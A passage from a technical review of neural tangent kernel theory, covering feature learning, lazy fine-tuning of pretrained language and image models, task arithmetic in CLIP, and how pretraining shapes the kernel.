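where σ² is the strength of the noise. This term is smallest when K and B share their eigenvectors and the large eigenvalues of K go with the small eigenvalues of B. For example, if K has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and B has eigenvalues 1 and 3, this pairing gives a determinant of 5 × 4 = 20, while the opposite pairing gives 13 × 2 = 26. The kernel would thus tend to learn fastest in directions that many parameter settings can produce.

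For ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues argue that these are the smooth directions, because a rougher change requires rearranging more of the boundaries where units switch on or off. A preference for smooth functions helps only if the signal is smooth, so this part of the theory does not explain alignment with an arbitrary target.

The effect of noise disappears when σ is zero. Noise cannot be the only cause of alignment, since linear networks align without it, but it could add to the alignment that the residual produces. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing noisy and noiseless training at the same loss but have not yet run this test. The theory assumes a uniform kind of noise that ordinary minibatches do not produce. It shows which orientation of the kernel has lower free energy but does not prove that a given network can reach it. The theory also does not derive the neural feature ansatz,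 because B is a different matrix from W'W or G.

### A sufficient mechanism

The recursive feature machine shows that repeatedly stretching the inputs along sensitive directions is enough to learn useful features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that, on 12 portrait tasks, the top eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with that of the network's first-layer W'W. This doesn't establish that networks learn features in the same way, because two models that have learned similar functions will be sensitive to similar inputs, however they learned them.

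Boix-Adsera and colleagues give a more direct reason for caution. They built a second machine that updates M with a symmetric version of their convergence formula instead of G. It averaged 85.22 per cent accuracy across 120 of the tabular datasets, compared with 85.10 for the original rule and 83.71 for the fixed kernel. It also learned the hidden bits and grokked modular addition, although the two machines ended with different matrices for addition. Since two different update rules work about equally well, the success of one cannot show that networks follow it.

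The machine also learns only a linear transformation of the original inputs, whereas a deep network can build later features out of earlier ones. To show that networks depend on this mechanism, one would have to prevent W'W from aligning with G in a network that still fits its training data, and check whether its test error rises.

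## Fine-tuning and large pretrained models

Much practical training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned features from a large dataset, and fine-tunes it on a smaller one for a particular task. A fixed kernel might describe fine-tuning well even if it describes pretraining badly. This kernel is the empirical NTK at the pretrained parameters, so it includes any changes pretraining made to the tangent features. The argument that networks in the NTK limit cannot transfer what they have learned concerns kernels fixed at random initialization, so it does not apply here.

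### Why pretraining could make later training lazy

Training is lazy when the ratio κ = |f₀ − y| ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² is small. Pretraining can shrink the numerator by bringing the initial outputs f₀ close to the new labels. It can also strengthen the kernel where the new task needs it. In a linearized network, the shortest parameter change that removes a residual r has length

√(r'K⁻¹r).

If the residual r is an eigenvector of the tangent kernel K with eigenvalue λ, the linearized model fits it by moving the parameters a distance |r|/√λ. Halving the residual halves this distance, and making λ 100 times larger divides it by ten. If the parameters move a short enough distance, the tangent features stay almost unchanged. However, pretraining might also increase the curvature ‖D²f‖, so a good starting point does not guarantee lazy training.

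In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) turned the first of these ideas into a theorem. They assume that as the pretrained network gets wider, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output tends to zero on every example of the new task. For the squared loss, this means the residual also tends to zero. If the output also stays finite and fine-tuning can still change it, the network follows its linearization and its tangent features stay fixed.

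The assumption is, in effect, that a wide enough pretrained model already solves the task. This is more plausible if the task is phrased as a problem the model was trained on in pretraining. For example, a masked language model learns to fill in missing words. To classify a film review, one can append a prompt, such as "It was" followed by a blank, and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The alternative, attaching a new output layer, violates the assumption because the layer starts with no information about the task.

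### Fourteen language tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-base, a masked language model with 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks. They used 16 or 64 training examples per label, and 512 in some tests. They compared fine-tuning with a kernel method that used the NTK at the pretrained parameters and could add its predictions to the pretrained model's output. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the fine-tuned network first and the kernel second.

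| Task | Before training | 16 per label | 64 per label | 512 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 79.0 | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (CR) | 86.2 | 93.3 / 93.2 | 94.3 / 93.7 | 94.3 / 94.4 |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 53.1 | 60.0 / 60.0 | 68.9 / 66.5 | 76.3 / 74.2 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 51.2 | 62.1 / 60.1 | 72.8 / 67.3 | 81.9 / 76.1 |
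| Implication, contradiction or neither (MNLI) | 48.1 | 59.2 / 53.0 | 68.7 / 60.4 | 78.4 / 67.4 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 27.4 | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |

On the sentiment tasks, the kernel nearly matches the network at every dataset size. With more data, the gap widens on MNLI and QNLI, as one would expect if the network has to move further to fit more examples. The gap narrows on TREC, however, so more data does not always increase the advantage of a kernel that changes during training.

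Good kernel performance shows that the pretrained tangent features suit the task, but fine-tuning may still change them. Malladi and colleagues therefore made two further checks. They inserted the fine-tuned parameters into the linearization of the pretrained model to measure how much of the improvement remained, and they compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning. By their criteria, the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those 12 also passed both checks.

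These counts depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand. The kernel had to reach 90 per cent of the fine-tuned network's score, and the linearization had to keep half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel counted as fixed if the average relative change in its entries was below 2. This last threshold is loose, since a kernel whose entries had all doubled would pass. The raw scores are more informative. With 64 examples per label and the Adam optimizer, the linearization kept 93 per cent of the improvement on film reviews but only 35 per cent on MNLI. With 16 examples per label, its accuracy on MNLI was 43.6 per cent, lower than the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

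When the researchers replaced the prompt with a new output layer, the kernel's accuracy on film reviews with 64 examples per label fell from 89.2 to 77.7 per cent, while the fine-tuned network's fell only from 89.7 to 85.6. The network could make up for much of the missing prompt by changing its features.

Malladi and colleagues suggest that the kernel fails on tasks with unnatural prompts. The TREC prompt is little more than a colon, and in MNLI the word "Maybe" between two sentences often makes no grammatical sense. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and the textual entailment tasks don't fit it neatly. Before fine-tuning, the model was near chance on RTE and well above chance on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33 per cent, yet the kernel did well on RTE and badly on MNLI. Accuracy before fine-tuning therefore does not by itself predict whether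 fine-tuning will be lazy. How the remaining error aligns with the kernel may matter more, but these experiments did not measure it.

The kernel account also helps to explain low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method for fine-tuning with fewer trainable parameters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA with a small inner dimension. If B starts random and A starts at zero, the gradient with respect to A is B' times the gradient with respect to W. This random projection nearly preserves inner products if the inner dimension is large enough, so the NTK hardly changes. This explains why LoRA can match full fine-tuning, but the explanation applies only to tasks where full fine-tuning is itself lazy.

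### Adding and subtracting tasks

Image models give a clearer case of fine-tuning that is not lazy. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, on eight tasks such as recognizing cars, traffic signs and satellite photographs. Accuracy dropped substantially when they put the fine-tuned parameters into the linearization of the pretrained model. But training the linearized model directly came close to the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on most tasks. The pretrained kernel was therefore nearly good enough for most of these tasks, even though ordinary fine-tuning did not stay in the kernel regime.

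In task arithmetic, a task vector is a model's parameters after fine-tuning minus its parameters before. Adding the task vectors of several tasks to the pretrained parameters can produce one model that performs all of them, and subtracting a task vector can make the model forget that task. Some researchers explained this by supposing that fine-tuning is linear.

Linearity is not enough, as a short calculation shows. In a linearized model, the task vector for task 1 can be written as Σᵢ vᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), a weighted sum of tangent features at that task's training inputs. Adding it changes the output at any input x by

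Σᵢ vᵢK(xᵢ, x).

The changes from different tasks add up exactly, but they can still interfere. Task 2 is unaffected by task 1 only if the change from task 1 is close to zero on task 2's inputs, for example because the kernel assigns low similarity to inputs from different tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found signs of this in CLIP, where the kernel eigenfunctions that represented the satellite task were much stronger on satellite photographs than on pictures of cars.

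They then added the task vectors of all eight tasks and measured the average accuracy in per cent for three sizes of model.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linearized model | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Fine-tuning of the linearized model | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

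Subtracting a task vector also made the linearized models forget more of that task. In the smallest model, accuracy on the forgotten task fell to 10.9 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on a control task. A fixed kernel can therefore be an advantage for combining tasks, though its lead in task addition was smallest in the largest model.

Pretraining was essential. When the researchers repeated the experiment from random parameters, ordinary training of the smallest model reached 48.5 per cent accuracy on single tasks, but adding the task vectors gave 5.5 per cent, about the same as an untrained network. The linearized model reached 27.8 per cent on single tasks and 3.8 per cent after addition. Pretraining had thus given the tangent features a structure that separates the tasks, which is a useful change in the kernel but different from alignment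 with any one task's labels.

Later work has tried to enforce both linearity and separation between tasks. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies often assumed fine-tuning stays near the linear approximation without measuring how near, and shows that penalizing movement away from the pretrained model can keep fine-tuning close to that approximation. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty during linearized fine-tuning to stop one task from disturbing the others. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) instead trains only the attention parts of CLIP, which gave better combined models than either ordinary or linearized fine-tuning over a wide range of task-vector weights.

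### When fine-tuning should change the features

Whether a pretrained kernel should stay fixed depends on how the new task relates to the old one. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyzed this dependence in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, using a model related to the one Woodworth and colleagues solved. The model's output is β·x, where each coefficient βᵢ is the difference between two products, each a first-layer weight times an output weight. Fine-tuning starts from an output of zero, with the first-layer weights keeping their pretrained size and the output weights reset to a common value γ.

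Among all solutions that fit the new data, fine-tuning finds the one with the lowest total cost. The cost of a coefficient βᵢ depends on a threshold

sᵢ = 2c(1 + δ)(1 + √(1 + (bᵢ/c)²)) + γ²,

where bᵢ is the coefficient learned in pretraining and c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The number δ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if the first layer started smaller than the output layer. As in the model of Woodworth and colleagues, the cost is quadratic for small coefficients, here about βᵢ²/(2sᵢ) well below the threshold, and favours few nonzero coefficients well above it.

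For example, let c = 0.001 and γ = 0, and compare an input used in pretraining (bᵢ = 1) with one that was not (bᵢ = 0). If the layers started equal, the thresholds are about 2 and 0.004. The penalty on a coefficient of 0.5 is 0.06 for the old input and 1.30 for the new one, so fine-tuning is strongly biased toward reusing old inputs. But it is not biased toward using only a few of them, because 0.5 is below their threshold. With δ = −0.99, the old input's threshold falls to 0.02 and the penalties become 0.91 and 2.45. Fine-tuning is still biased toward old inputs, though less strongly, and is now also biased toward using few of them.

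Anguita and colleagues prove that there is always such a trade-off, so no initialization gives both preferences at full strength. They distinguish four regimes.

| Regime | How to reach it | What fine-tuning prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, ignores pretraining | Large c or large γ | Small Σβᵢ² |
| Lazy, uses pretraining | Small c, δ near 1 | Small Σβᵢ²/\|bᵢ\| |
| Rich, ignores pretraining | δ near −1, γ near 0 | Small Σ\|βᵢ\| |
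| Rich, uses pretraining | Small c and γ, intermediate δ | Few coefficients, mostly on old inputs |

The second regime amounts to regression with a fixed kernel that pretraining has aligned with the old task. In the calculations, pretraining used a tenth of all inputs. If the new task used the same inputs, lowering δ made generalization worse, because the pretrained kernel already suited the task. If the new task used only a tenth of those inputs, lowering δ helped, because the network could reuse the old features and narrow them down. When there was too little pretraining data to learn the old task perfectly, a negative δ could help even if both tasks used the same inputs. The error formulas rely on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but simulations matched them.

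Anguita and colleagues also pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart, repeating this for 50 random splits. Shrinking the earlier layers before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the order of the scales was not consistent. Enlarging all the initial weights reduced accuracy. After fine-tuning with the helpful settings, the last layer's activations occupied fewer dimensions, mostly within those that pretraining had produced. This matches the fourth regime, but the experiment measured hidden activations, not the NTK.

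### The stable-kernel assumption

Researchers who analyse the fine-tuning of large language models often replace the assumption of a fixed kernel with a weaker one. The kernel may grow, but its relative structure must stay the same, so if training on one example affects a second example more than a third, it continues to do so. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, call this a relatively stable kernel.

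As with silent alignment, a kernel that changes only in size affects the speed of training but not its path. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) proves a version of this and reports that a language model's NTK changes during fine-tuning, but its directional structure remains "remarkably stable". On this account, fine-tuning mainly amplifies directions already in the pretrained kernel. The paper also states that computing the NTK exactly is infeasible for large language models, so the evidence presumably rests on an approximation.

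Overall similarity can also hide changes that matter. Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and fine-tuning raises the second to 5. The cosine between the kernels before and after fine-tuning is 0.999, but the network now learns the pattern corresponding to the second eigenvalue five times as fast. This is a large change if the new task lies along that pattern.

Much of the other support comes from a single 2025 study, Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Huang and colleagues rely on its tests, which they describe as covering full fine-tuning of base models for a limited time. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites the same tests and goes further, treating it as a reasonable hypothesis that examples also influence one another in similar ways in pretraining and later training.

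Huang and colleagues assumed a stable kernel to study how models gain and lose safe behaviour, which is what "alignment" means in their title. They fine-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters toward a behaviour, then away from it, then toward it again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour in the third, even when they started that stage with similar scores. The theory predicts this because the first stage changes the probabilities of different answers in ways that the score doesn't measure. But relearning would also be faster if the first stage had strengthened the kernel along the behaviour, so the experiments cannot confirm the assumption. Huang and colleagues say that the quantities in their theory are intractable to measure at this scale and that its validity at industrial scale is unclear.

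### The kernel during pretraining

The pretrained kernel is a product of training, which raises the question of when it forms. In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the NTK of a vision transformer on ten training images during 800 epochs of pretraining. Its distance from a fixed reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. In plots of the ten-by-ten matrix, a clear pattern had appeared by epoch 139, and the matrices from epoch 219 onward looked nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the kernel settles within 50 to 200 epochs.

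A falling learning rate cannot explain why the kernel settled, because the rate was still about 87 per cent of its peak at epoch 219. But ten images give only 55 distinct similarities, and slow changes like those Vyas and colleagues found on logarithmic axes would be hard to see in such plots. The researchers also did not compare the kernel with any labels, so it is unclear whether it settled in a direction that suits the task.

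The evidence is thinner still for language models. None of these studies tracks the NTK's alignment through the pretraining of a large language model. The closest is Lin's study of Gemma-3-270M, which examined a finished model on 1,024 short passages. For each grammatical feature, Lin chose the best of the kernel's leading eigenvectors at each layer and tested how well it separated passages with the feature from those without. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the eigenvectors scored 0.994 for nouns and 0.758 for determiners, compared with 0.964 and 0.717 for the main directions of variation in the activations. Lin did not compare these scores with those of the untrained network, so it is unclear how much of this separation pretraining produced.

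The main obstacle is memory. For 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters, the tangent features contain 10 trillion numbers, which take up 40,000 gigabytes. Gemma has far more outputs, about 262,000, because it has one for each token in its vocabulary. Lin avoided storing the tangent features by using a method that needs only products of the kernel K with a vector v. If J is the matrix of tangent features, then K = JJ', and one can compute Kv as J(J'v) with one backward and one forward pass through the network. Finding the top k eigenvectors takes about 2k such products.

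Measuring alignment with a chosen target y should take less computation and memory than finding eigenvectors. The numerator y'Ky equals |J'y|², the squared length of a single gradient, and one can estimate ‖K‖² by averaging |Kv|² over a few random vectors v with entries +1 and −1. Memory is therefore not a good reason to skip this measurement during pretraining. Choosing y is harder. Alignment with the actual next words mixes signal with noise because the next word is partly unpredictable, and grammatical labels like Lin's cover only a small part of what a language model learns.
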